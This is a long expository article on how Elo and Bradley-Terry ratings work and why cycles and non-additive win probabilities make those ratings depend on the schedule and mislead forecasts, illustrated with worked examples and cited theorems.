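# Detecting intransitivity with Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

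## How Elo and Bradley-Terry turn past games into a ranking and a forecast

An Elo or Bradley-Terry rating estimates a player's strength from past games. The player may be a person, a team or a computer program. Sorting players by rating gives a ranking, and the gap between two ratings gives a forecast of how likely one player is to beat the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It applies to any contest between two things, including a taster's choice between two wines. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised his system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970. FIFA now ranks national football teams with a version of Elo, and AI researchers use both methods to rank game-playing programs and language models.

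Both methods place all players on a single line, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C too. A game is intransitive if it contains a cycle, in which A is more likely than not to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A, or a longer loop of the same kind. Rock-paper-scissors has a cycle by design, and some more complex games seem to have them too. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) lists the video games Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2 among those in which cycles occur in practice. No ranking of the players in a cycle is correct, but both methods still produce ratings, and the ratings alone don't show the problem.

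### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each player a rating r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in ratings into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every rating changes no forecast, so whoever fits the model has to choose a convention for the zero point, such as making the ratings sum to zero.

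The same assumption looks simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. A player who wins 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of ln 3, about 1.10. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A beating B are r_A − r_B. Odds therefore multiply along a chain: if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 2-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 4-to-1 favourite over C, an 80% chance. So the model constrains the size of an advantage as well as its direction, and the constraint on size causes a good deal of trouble later on.

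Nobody observes the ratings themselves. A statistician takes the whole record of games and looks for the ratings under which that record would have been most probable, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. Each game that i wins against j adds r_i − ln(e^r_i + e^r_j) to the logarithm of the record's probability, so the quantity to maximise is

Σ w_i r_i − Σ n_ij ln(e^r_i + e^r_j)

where w_i is the number of games i has won in all, n_ij is the number of games between i and j, the first sum runs over players and the second over pairs. The formula has no place for whom a player beat. Total wins and the schedule (how often each pair met) settle the ratings completely.

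With the best-fitting ratings, each player's expected wins over the games they played equal their actual wins. A player who has won more than the model expects needs a higher rating. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the same condition for a table in which every pair counts equally, where the forecast and observed winning rates must have the same row totals. Given enough games, the best-fitting ratings are also unique. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases this on a 1929 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, by which the fit has at most one best solution once one player's rating is fixed. A player who has won every game gets an infinite rating, but *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes penalised versions of the fit that keep it finite.

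### The Elo update

Elo ratings use the same curve in different units. On the usual scale of 400 points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and one Bradley-Terry unit is worth about 174 points. What differs is the way the numbers come about. Elo needs no record of past games, only the current ratings. After each game,

new R_A = old R_A + K × (result − forecast)

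where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a rating. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way.

Suppose that a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1700, with K = 32. The forecast for the weaker player was 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)), or 0.24. A win counts as 1, so the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), about 24 points, and rises to 1524, while the loser drops to 1676. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only about 8 points, and the weaker player would have lost the same number. If the two play again immediately, the forecast for the weaker player is 0.29.

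Federations vary the details. Under its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) takes the forecast from a table, which also gives .76 and .24 for a gap of 200 points. K is 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players who have never reached 2400, and 10 for those who have. FIDE publishes a new list on the first day of each month and applies all of a player's surpluses and shortfalls for the period at once, so the order of games within a month makes no difference.

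Elo's rule can be used without any theory of probability, but it is closely tied to Bradley-Terry. The Elo update takes one small step to increase the Bradley-Terry likelihood as each game arrives, instead of finding the maximum-likelihood fit for all games together. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only with the logistic curve. Elo's book used the bell curve, which makes the match approximate, though the practical difference is slight.

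### A ranking at every date

Elo processes games in order, so it produces a temporal ranking, which orders the players at any given date using only the games played up to then. An example with three players who each start at 1500 and play three games, with K = 32, shows how the ranking changes.

| After this game | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 1516.0 | 1484.0 | 1500.0 | A, C, B |
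| B beats C | 1516.0 | 1500.7 | 1483.3 | A, B, C |
| C beats A | 1498.5 | 1500.7 | 1500.8 | C, B, A |

If the same three results arrive in a different order, with C beating A first, then A beating B, then B beating C, the final Elo ranking is B, A, C. The Bradley-Terry fit does not depend on the order and gives all three players the same rating, since each has one win from two games.

Whether the order of games should matter depends on the players. Chess players improve and decline, so an old result is less informative than a recent one. A fixed version of a language model does not change between comparisons, and Liu and colleagues treat the order effect in that case as pure error. Reshuffling the same records often gives different Elo scores, and evaluators commonly average over many random shuffles to reduce this variation. Bradley-Terry can also account for time. Refitting it every month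 to all the games so far shows how the ranking changes, and Cattelan cites a version for tennis that gives less weight to older matches.

A temporal ranking is also fairly noisy. In a simulation of 30 players with fixed strengths and K averaging 20, Szczecinski found that a player's settled rating still varied with a standard deviation of about 42 points. By his rule of thumb, ratings take about 70 to 100 games to settle at that K. With a larger K, they settle sooner but vary more. He also estimates that a player who leads another by √(174K) points is about 84% likely to be the better one. At the top of chess, where K is 10, that lead is about 42 points. In March 2026, every gap between neighbours in FIDE's top 20 was under 20 points, so the order of two adjacent players may well be wrong, or change from month to month, even without a cycle.

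### Scoring the forecasts

A ranking built from games in time order also gives a forecast of the next game, which can be checked against the result. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) have the forecaster give a probability for each game, knowing only who is playing and the results of all earlier games. Each game affects only later ratings, so the whole record can serve as a test. Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to the complete record fail this requirement because they already use the results they are supposed to forecast. Refitting the model before each game, using only earlier games, solves the problem.

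The usual score for a forecast is log loss. If the forecast gave the winner a chance p, the loss for that game is −ln p, and the score is the average over all games, with lower being better. In the worked example, the forecast gave the winner a 0.24 chance, so the loss is 1.43. It would have been 0.27 had the favourite won. Always forecasting 50% scores ln 2, or 0.693, which makes a natural baseline. The average loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true chance. If the 1500-rated player really does win 24% of such games, the Elo forecast scores 0.551 on average. If the players are actually evenly matched, the same forecast averages 0.850, which is worse than the baseline.

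For the games in the table above, the forecasts gave the three winners chances of 50%, 47.7% and 45.3%. The losses are 0.693, 0.740 and 0.792, which average 0.742. That is worse than the baseline, but three games are far too few to support a conclusion.

A forecast can score poorly for several reasons. One is that true chances may not follow the rating gap, as the forecast assumes. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) identifies this as the crucial assumption, since players need not perform as their ratings predict. Noise in the ratings also makes forecasts worse, even when the assumption holds. In Szczecinski's simulation, the true chances followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, yet the plain Elo forecasts were overconfident at K = 60. Dividing the rating gaps by about 1.45 before forecasting cut the log loss from 0.62 to 0.60. At K = 20, a similar correction made no visible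 improvement.

### Transitive, additive and cyclic games

The win-probability matrix is a table of the true chances for every pairing, which a rating system estimates from results. Four kinds of matrix matter here. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, a small change in A's chance of beating C is enough to move from each kind to the next.

| A's chance against C | Kind of game |
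|---|---|
| 69% | additive |
| 65% | strongly transitive, but not additive |
| 55% | weakly transitive, but not strongly |
| 40% | a cycle |

A game is additive when the log-odds of every pairing equal the difference between the two players' ratings, as Bradley-Terry and Elo assume. If the odds are 1.5 to 1 that A beats B and 1.5 to 1 that B beats C, then the odds that A beats C must be 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. Balduzzi and colleagues give a test that doesn't require ratings: Elo can reproduce the matrix of win probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds of A against B, B against C and C against A sum to zero for every three players.

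Strong stochastic transitivity requires a consistent ranking but not the rating arithmetic. In the definition Tang and colleagues use, players can be ranked so that the higher of any two does at least as well as the lower against every opponent. This holds if A beats C 65% of the time, since A then does better than B against C. It fails at 55%, because A beats B but B does better against C. The game is still weakly transitive, which requires only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

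Every additive game is strongly transitive, and every strongly transitive game is weakly transitive, but neither converse holds. At 40%, C is the favourite against A, so even weak transitivity fails and no sensible ranking exists. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that the results of a Bradley-Terry analysis are then difficult to interpret. The two middle rows make cycles harder to detect, because ratings misjudge them even though they contain no cycle.

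All of these definitions concern true chances of winning. A cyclic triple is three players whose actual results form a loop, which can happen by luck. If three equal players play each other once, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are loops, so a quarter of such mini-tournaments produce a cyclic triple by luck alone. The loop in the Elo table above could easily have arisen this way.

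### Three players in a loop

The running example is a true cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each favourite's log-odds of winning are 0.85, so the log-odds around the loop sum to 2.54. In an additive game, they would sum to zero.

Suppose each pair plays 100 games and the results match the chances exactly. A wins 70 games against B and 30 against C, for 100 wins from 200 games, and B and C also win 100 each. The Bradley-Terry fit depends on total wins and the schedule, which are the same for all three players, so they get equal ratings and every forecast is 50%. Equal ratings give each player 100 expected wins, the number each actually won, and there is no other solution. More games in the same proportions would not change the forecasts. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, all three options get the same Elo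 rating, so the forecast for paper against rock is 50%, even though paper never loses to rock.

Three players of exactly equal strength who split every pairing 50–50 would also win 100 of their 200 games each. Their ratings and forecasts would be identical to those of the players in the cycle, so no one could tell the two groups apart from the ratings alone.

Three players have three pairings, each with its own win probability, but only two independent rating gaps. A third number is needed to describe how strongly the results form a loop, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. With 100 players there are 4,950 pairings and only 99 independent gaps, so many different matrices of win probabilities share the same ratings.

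Elo's game-by-game version differs slightly because its ratings never settle. They fluctuate around a common level, and the lead passes from one player to another. The same thing happens with three equal players, so a changing leader is weak evidence of a cycle. Comparing each player's forecasts with that player's overall results does not reveal the cycle either. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that Elo forecasts are right on average for any player who appears often enough, provided the ratings do not diverge, even when the underlying model is false. In the running example, A's forecast is 50% and A wins 50% of games. The forecasts are 20 percentage points too low against B and 20 too high against C, and these errors cancel over A's whole record.

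The cycle might still be detectable in a few places, including the forecast errors for each pair. A forecaster who knew the true 70% chances would average a log loss of 0.611 on these games, compared with 0.693 for the ratings. The 0.693 means little without that comparison, because the ratings would also score 0.693 on three equal players, where it is the best possible score.

The schedule also affects the ratings. The three ratings were equal because every pair met equally often. *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2025) proves that in any game that is not additive, the ratings depend on who plays whom.

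The last option is to fit a richer model, with parameters that plain ratings lack. The simplest keeps a separate win rate for every pair of players. Multi-dimensional Elo (mElo), which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, adds a short list of numbers to each player's rating, so that a player can be strong against one opponent and weak against another of the same overall level. If a richer model forecasts new games better than plain ratings do, the ratings have missed something, possibly a cycle.

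## What a cycle does to the ratings: mathematical results

The equal ratings in the running example contain no information about who beats whom, but in most games the ratings lose only part of that information. A theorem about flows on networks separates exactly what ratings can represent from what they can't. The part they can't represent still affects the ratings, because it makes them depend on the schedule.

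### The Hodge decomposition

Write L_ij for the log-odds of i beating j, and put these numbers in a table with a row for each player. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed that any such table splits into two parts:

L_ij = (r_i − r_j) + C_ij

The first part consists of differences between ratings, as in an additive game. The second is the cyclic component C, in which every row sums to zero, so no player comes out ahead overall. Balduzzi and colleagues count every pair equally. In their version, a player's rating r_i is the average of row i, counting a zero for the player against itself, and C is what remains after subtracting the rating differences.

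The split is unique. If there were two, their rating parts would differ by a table of rating differences r_i − r_j whose rows all sum to zero. When the ratings r_i are chosen to sum to zero, row i sums to n r_i, where n is the number of players. Every r_i is therefore zero, and the two splits are the same.

In the running example, A's row reads 0, 0.85, −0.85, which averages zero. The rows for B and C contain the same three numbers in another order. All the ratings are therefore zero and the whole matrix is cyclic. A less symmetrical cycle has something in both parts. Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 55%:

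| Pairing | Log-odds | Difference in ratings | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.386 | 0.722 | 0.664 |
| B against C | 0.405 | −0.259 | 0.664 |
| C against A | 0.201 | −0.463 | 0.664 |

The ratings are 0.395 for A, −0.068 for C and −0.327 for B. C is rated above B, although B beats C 60% of the time. With three players, the cyclic component is always the same in each pairing and equals a third of the sum of the log-odds around the loop.

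The two parts are also orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original log-odds. The cyclic component's share of that total is a natural measure of how much the ratings miss, and in the table above it is 62%. A game can have a non-zero cyclic component without having a cycle. If the component had been 0.4 in this example instead of 0.664, A would have been a slight favourite against C, and the game would have been transitive but not additive.

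Describing the cyclic component for m players takes (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 numbers, while describing the ratings takes m − 1. With ten players, that is 36 and 9 numbers, respectively.

Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, explain the same condition through betting. They call a game arbitrage-free if nobody can expect to make money by betting on results around a loop, which requires a loop of wins to be equally likely in both directions. In the running example, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in three games is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that all three results are reversed is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The first is 12.7 times as likely as the second, and the natural logarithm of 12.7 is 2.54, the sum of log-odds around the loop. Similarly, if changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars leaves a profit, no single list of prices can match all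 three exchange rates.

Real records rarely include every pairing. Jiang and colleagues therefore choose the ratings that minimise

Σ n_ij (L_ij − (r_i − r_j))²

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. They treat the remaining error as a check on the ranking: if it is large, no single ranking describes the data well. Missing pairings also make it unsafe to look only at groups of three. Suppose that four players meet only in a ring, A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A, and that the player named first in each pairing wins 70% of the time. No three of them have all played each other, so there is no triple to check, yet the log-odds around the ring sum to 3.39. When every pair has met, checking all the triples is enough.

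Jiang and colleagues separate inconsistencies that appear in triples from those that appear only in longer loops of this kind. They suggest that if nearly all of the inconsistency is in triples, the order of players close together in the ranking is doubtful, but the order of players far apart is probably right. For example, the order of the players ranked 27th, 28th and 29th may be unreliable, while those ranked 4th, 60th and 100th are still in the right order.

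### The point where ratings stop moving

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings can differ slightly from those in the Hodge decomposition. The decomposition averages log-odds, whereas Elo and Bradley-Terry match probabilities so that expected wins equal actual wins. In an additive game, the ratings are the same. In the lopsided cycle above, with every pair meeting equally often, Bradley-Terry gives A 0.341, C −0.068 and B −0.273, which is the same order as in the Hodge decomposition but with smaller gaps.

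Hamilton and colleagues work out where Elo ratings go when the game is not additive. They suppose that each game is between a pair drawn at random, with a fixed probability q_ij for the pair i and j, and that i then wins with a fixed probability P_ij. Writing σ for the logistic function, the expected change in i's rating from the next game is

K × Σ_j q_ij (P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j))

Ratings stop moving on average when this is zero for every player, which means that for each i

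Σ_j q_ij P_ij = Σ_j q_ij σ(r_i − r_j)

Hamilton and colleagues call this the stability equation. The left side is the chance that i plays in the next game and wins it, and the right side is the ratings' forecast of that chance. The equation is the Bradley-Terry condition on total wins, with true chances in place of results. The ratings that satisfy it are the final ratings for that schedule, and they do not depend on K, which cancels out.

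If every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a schedule has exactly one set of final ratings that sum to zero if and only if it is connected, meaning that a chain of pairings links any two players. With a win probability of 0 or 1, a rating may grow without bound in size. Hamilton and colleagues prove that final ratings exist by first showing that when ratings are very far apart, the expected changes bring them closer together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, then guarantees a set of ratings with no expected change.

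They prove uniqueness by a geometrical argument, but an elementary one also works. Suppose that two sets of ratings both satisfy the equation, so that each player's forecast wins equal the same true figure in both sets. Take the player whose rating rises most from the first set to the second. That player's lead over each opponent grows or stays the same, so the player's forecast wins would grow unless every opponent's rating rose by just as much. Since the forecast wins are the same in both sets, all the opponents must have risen by the same amount, as must their own opponents, and so on through the whole schedule. Both sets sum to zero, so this equal rise must be zero and the sets are identical. If the schedule split into two groups that never played each other, the argument would cover only one group, and the equation would not determine the gap between the two groups' ratings.

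Tang and colleagues credit the mathematician David Aldous with a 2017 proof that Elo's constant movement around the final ratings has exactly one stable long-run pattern, even if the model is false. Hamilton and colleagues leave open whether such a pattern exists. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2024) proves that ratings approach the pattern exponentially fast when the model is true and all pairs are equally likely to meet. The average distance from the true strengths is at most proportional to √K when K is small, so quartering K halves that limit. Cortez and Tossounian also point out that the long-run average of a player's rating usually differs slightly from the true strength.

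Ratings also need enough games to get close to the point where they converge. Szczecinski applied a convergence test to six years of FIFA's men's ranking and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged. A gap between two published rating lists may reflect only this lack of convergence.

### Why different schedules give different ratings

In an additive game, every connected schedule leads to the true ratings. The true ratings give the right forecast for every pairing, so they balance the stability equation term by term, whatever the weights q_ij. When the schedule is connected, the equation has no other solution.

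Hamilton and colleagues' central theorem is that if a game is not additive, at least two schedules give different final ratings. The proof uses schedules with as few pairings as possible. If each player is a dot and two dots are joined when those players meet, such a schedule is a spanning tree, which connects every player without forming a loop. A spanning tree for five players has four pairings.

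On a spanning tree, the ratings can fit every pairing exactly. Some player on the edge of the tree has only one opponent, so that player's line of the stability equation has a single term on each side, and the rating gap must equal the true log-odds of that pairing. Set this player aside, and somebody else is on the edge of what remains. Continuing in this way fixes every gap. The final rating gap between any two players is then the sum of the log-odds along the only path between them. (The published proof then subtracts the sum of all the ratings from each one to make them total zero. It should subtract the mean, but the rest of the argument is unaffected.)

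If the game is not additive, the log-odds around some loop do not sum to zero. For any two players on that loop, the two paths from one to the other therefore have different total log-odds. One spanning tree contains the first path, and another contains the second. Both trees are connected schedules, and they give the two players different rating gaps, which proves the theorem.

Few real competitions have a schedule without loops, but the result doesn't require one. The final ratings change continuously with the schedule, so adding a few games between the remaining pairs to each tree shifts its ratings only slightly, and the two sets of ratings still differ. As one schedule gradually changes into the other, the ratings pass through infinitely many intermediate values.

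### The running example under unequal schedules

Suppose that A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each 70% of the time, but that A and C never play each other. A's final rating is 147 points above B's, and B's is 147 above C's. A therefore leads C by 294 points, which implies that A has an 84% chance of beating C, when the true chance is 30%.

If the only games are B against C and C against A, the order becomes B, C, A, with B now 294 points ahead of A. If the only games are C against A and A against B, the order is C, A, B. The players are the same in all three cases, but each ranks first once, second once and last once.

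Mixed schedules fall in between. In the table below, A–B and B–C are equally common, and the ratings average 1500.

| Share of games A–B, B–C, C–A | A | B | C | Forecast for A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 | 50% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 1535 | 1500 | 1465 | 60% |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 1577 | 1500 | 1423 | 71% |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 1630 | 1500 | 1370 | 82% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 1647 | 1500 | 1353 | 84% |

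A modest imbalance in how often the pairs meet is enough to produce a clear but meaningless ranking. When A and C meet half as often as the other pairs do, A is rated 70 points above C, although C wins 70% of their games.

For three players, the stability equation requires the forecast errors, taken in order round the loop, to be inversely proportional to how often each pair meets. In the 40%, 40%, 20% schedule, the forecasts are 15 percentage points too low for A against B and for B against C, and 30 points too low for C against A. The pair that meets least therefore has the worst forecast, and also the fewest results from which to detect the error.

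In the last row of the table, A and C never play each other, so no method can detect the cycle from the games. A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The ratings forecast exactly these rates, so their log loss on the games played is the best any forecaster could achieve. The record would look the same if A beat C 84% of the time, as the ratings predict.

Hamilton and colleagues illustrate the effect by simulating rock-paper-scissors. Each of three players chooses a different favourite option 90% of the time, and a coin flip decides any draw. The player who favours paper beats the one who favours rock 86% of the time, and the other two pairings work the same way. In the first run, the rock and paper players met in 80% of games and each of the other pairs in 10%. In the second, the rock and scissors players met in 80%. The update constant was small, equal to a K of about 3.5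 points, to reduce noise. All players started with equal ratings, and over 1,000 games the two sets of ratings moved towards different points. Solving the stability equation shows that the paper player's rating settles 236 points above the rock player's under the first schedule, while the rock player's settles 236 points above the scissors player's under the second. The simulation appears only in the published article, but an earlier version, *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024), contains the same theorems.

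### The Elotope

Hamilton and colleagues define the Elotope as the set of all final ratings that some connected schedule can produce. It is a single point if the game is additive, and otherwise a connected region that grows with the cyclic component.

In the running example, the Elotope can be described by three leads, A's over B, B's over C and C's over A, which must add up to zero. Some schedule produces these leads whenever all three are below 147 points. In that schedule, the number of times each pair meets is inversely proportional to its forecast error. Plotted in two dimensions, these leads fill the inside of a triangle. The three corners come from schedules that leave out one pairing, and only those schedules can produce a lead of 147 points.

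All six possible rankings lie inside this triangle, including C, B, A, which is wrong about two of the three pairings. If C and A play 69% of the games and the other two pairs split the rest, C's final rating is 1550, B's is 1500 and A's is 1450. An organiser could put any of the three on top by choosing the schedule, without changing the result of any game.

The corners play the same role in larger groups. Each forecast error has the same sign as the gap between the true log-odds and the rating difference, so the stable ratings are a weighted least-squares fit of the kind that Jiang and colleagues use. The weights depend on the schedule and on the ratings themselves. Such a fit is a weighted average of the ratings from spanning trees, so under any schedule, one player's final lead over another is at most the largest sum of log-odds along any path between them. In the running example, the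 path from A to C through B gives a limit of 294 points. There are 3 spanning trees with three players, 16 with four and 100 million with ten.

A large Elotope is not always a practical problem. Hamilton and colleagues note that when ratings are far apart, forecasts are already close to 0% or 100%, so moderate changes to the ratings barely affect the forecasts.

### When the schedule follows the ratings

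The theorem assumes a fixed schedule, but many competitions choose opponents by rating, since evenly matched games are more interesting. The schedule then changes with the ratings. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings sometimes failed to converge when the choice of pairs depended on current ratings, and they suggest the changing schedule as an explanation.

Matchmaking can also cause the opposite problem, by keeping a ranking in place. Suppose that a matchmaker gives each pair of neighbours in the ranking 45% of the games and the pair of top and bottom players only 10%. If the ranking in the running example is A, B, C, the schedule is the third row of the table above, and the final ratings of 1577, 1500 and 1423 preserve that ranking. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B would persist in the same way, and chance in the early games would decide which of the three emerged.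 With a small K, random fluctuations would seldom close gaps of 77 points, so the ranking could look stable for a long time.

### Refitting the same games with different weights

How often each pair plays has no systematic effect on the ratings in an additive game but can change them in any other, so varying the schedule can reveal a cyclic component. An analyst can do this without new games by fitting Bradley-Terry to the existing record, then refitting it with some pairs' games given more weight and others' less. If the game is additive, both fits estimate the same true ratings and differ only by chance, so a difference too large for chance to explain shows that the game is not additive.

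Suppose each pair in the running example has played 100 games, and each favourite won 70. With equal weights, A and C have the same rating. If the games between C and A have a weight of 10 and the other two pairs have weights of 45 each, A is 154 points ahead of C. For three equal players with the same number of games, chance alone would produce shifts with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The observed shift is seven times as large, which is too large to attribute to luck. If each pair had played only 10 games and each favourite had won 7, the shift would still be 154 points, but the standard deviation would be about 68, so the result would be suggestive at best.

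Bradley-Terry suits this test better than Elo, because the game-by-game noise in Elo ratings could hide a real shift. The analyst also has to choose the weights in advance, because trying dozens of weightings and reporting the largest shift will produce an impressive one even in an additive game.

With only three players, the shift from refitting is roughly a fixed multiple of the sum of the log-odds around the loop, so it is simpler to compute that sum directly. Refitting is more useful in a large league, where most pairs have played too few games to judge each loop separately, because it can pool evidence from many loops.

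Ratings that stay the same under a new weighting don't rule out a cycle. The theorem guarantees that some two schedules give different ratings, but not that any particular two will. The ratings don't change if the new weighting affects only pairs whose forecasts were already right, and the effects of two loops can cancel. If the record has no loops, as when A never plays C, every weighting gives the same ratings. A shift doesn't prove that there is a cycle either, because transitive games that are not additive also cause shifts. Improving players can cause them too, if some pairs met mainly in early games and others mainly in late ones.

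### The risk of circular reasoning

Hamilton and colleagues also propose measuring intransitivity directly by comparing the sizes of the two parts of the Hodge decomposition. This requires the true winning chance for every pair, which takes many games to estimate, and they have not yet applied the measure to real data. They warn against using Elo forecasts for pairs that have seldom or never met, because Elo assumes transitivity and a measure of intransitivity cannot rely on that assumption.

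The shortcut fails in the running example. If A and C have never played, it uses Elo's prediction that A has an 84% chance of winning. The log-odds around the loop are then 0.85 for A against B, 0.85 for B against C and −1.69 for C against A, which add up to zero apart from rounding. The measure would indicate a perfectly additive game whatever A's true chance against C was, because the prediction was calculated by assuming additivity, the property being tested.

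Refitting under different weights avoids this problem, although it uses the same ratings. If additivity holds, the ratings should stay the same when the weights change, apart from noise, and refitting to the games tests whether they do. This method does not fill in results for pairs that have not met.

Using Elo forecasts to fill in missing results can hide a real cycle. Random results can cause the opposite error by adding cycles that the players don't have. Strang and colleagues prove that replacing missing results with random ones overstates intransitivity on average, because random results don't tend to follow any ranking.

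## Poor fit without a cycle: transitive games that Elo misjudges

Poor forecasts, or ratings that change with the schedule, can show that a game's log-odds are not additive, but they don't show that the game contains a cycle. It may still be possible to rank the players so that each is favored against everyone ranked below.

### Three players who never choose paper

Suppose A, B and C play rock-paper-scissors but never choose paper. A plays rock 75% of the time, B 50% and C 25%, and each plays scissors otherwise. A coin flip decides draws. A wins outright against B when A plays rock and B plays scissors, which happens 37.5% of the time, and loses outright 12.5% of the time. The other half of the games are draws, and A wins half of those, for a total of 62.5%. The same calculation applies to the other two pairings.

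| Pairing | True chance | Log-odds | Bradley-Terry forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 62.5% | 0.511 | 63.1% |
| B against C | 62.5% | 0.511 | 63.1% |
| A against C | 75% | 1.099 | 74.4% |

The ranking A, B, C puts the favourite first in every pairing, and the game is strongly transitive. *To stay discovered* (2018) proves that a game is strongly transitive if and only if, for every three players where X is the favourite against Y and Y against Z, X's chance against Z is at least the larger of the other two chances. Here 75% is more than 62.5%. But the log-odds of 0.511 and 0.511 add up to 1.022, not 1.099, so the game is not additive. The Hodge decomposition gives it a cyclic component of 0.026 in each pairing, although there is no cycle.

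Elo misjudges this game because it uses a logistic curve, while a player's chance of winning follows a straight line: 50% plus half the difference in how often the two players choose rock. A rating system that used a straight line instead would fit these players perfectly with one number each.

The misfit in the table is so small that it would take about 18,000 games per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. It is much larger with more extreme players. If A, B and C play rock 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, A beats B and B beats C with probability 72.5%, and A beats C with probability 95%. Bradley-Terry forecasts 76% for the first two pairings and 91% for the third, and about 240 games per pair would be enough to reject it. The ratings also depend noticeably on the schedule. If A and C never meet, the forecast for A against C is 87% instead of 91%. A large record could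 therefore give overwhelming evidence against Bradley-Terry even when there is no cycle.

### Learning the curve instead of assuming it

If the logistic curve is the only thing wrong, a better curve should repair the fit. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) estimates the curve from the results. The method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, sorts the pairs by rating gap, and finds the curve that best matches the observed win rates, requiring only that a larger gap never means a lower chance of winning. It then alternates between refitting the ratings and refitting the curve, and the error on the fitted games never increases. In experiments with simulated results and records of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis, the learned curve could improve both forecasts and rankings.

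A model of this kind still forecasts every game from the difference between two ratings, so it cannot represent a cycle, and any gain it brings must come from something other than modeling cycles. However, its learned curve can reach 0% or 100%, and a single upset then makes the log loss infinite.

For some transitive games, no curve that turns rating differences into win probabilities fits. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars, which travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel. Car 1 is also the most comfortable and car 4 the least. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they choose mainly by comfort. They prefer car 1 to car 2 75% of the time, car 3 to car 4 62.5%, car 1 to car 3 87.5%, and car 2 to car 4 every time.

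No set of ratings can produce those four numbers, whatever the curve. Since 75% is more than 62.5%, car 1's lead over car 2 must be larger than car 3's lead over car 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides makes car 1's lead over car 3 larger than car 2's lead over car 4. Yet buyers choose car 1 over car 3 less often than they choose car 2 over car 4. The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 is still correct for every pair. Shah and colleagues prove that for any number of items above three, some strongly transitive games stay a fixed distance away from every model with one number per item, so more data would not remove the error.

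This seems to happen in practice as well as in constructed examples. Shah and colleagues cite several experiments on human choices in which models with one number per option failed. They quote one such study, from 1997, which rejected all the curves it tried but added that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny."

### When the order is wrong too

In the games so far, Elo misjudged the size of an advantage but got the order right, though it can also get the order wrong. Tang and colleagues show that when every pair is equally likely to meet, the final Elo ratings rank players by average win rate. This follows from the stability equation, since a higher rating means more forecast wins.

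In a strongly transitive game the better of two players does at least as well against every opponent, so the average gives the correct order. A weakly transitive game carries no such guarantee. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 has the same narrow advantage over both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 heavily. Take 55% for the narrow advantage and 90% for the heavy one, with 100 games per pair:

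| Pairing | True chance | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 55% | 41% |
| 1 against 3 | 55% | 69% |
| 2 against 3 | 90% | 76% |

Player 1 wins 110 games out of 200 and player 2 wins 135, so Elo rates player 2 higher by 63 points. But player 1 is the favourite against both opponents, and 1, 2, 3 is the only ranking consistent with all three pairings. If player 1 beats each opponent with probability p, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability q, Elo makes this mistake whenever q > 3p − 1. This happens in a sixth of all the combinations in the family. At p = 0.6, q has to be above 0.8, and when p is above two-thirds the mistake is impossible. So a player can be rated below an opponent they usually beat even when there is no cycle.

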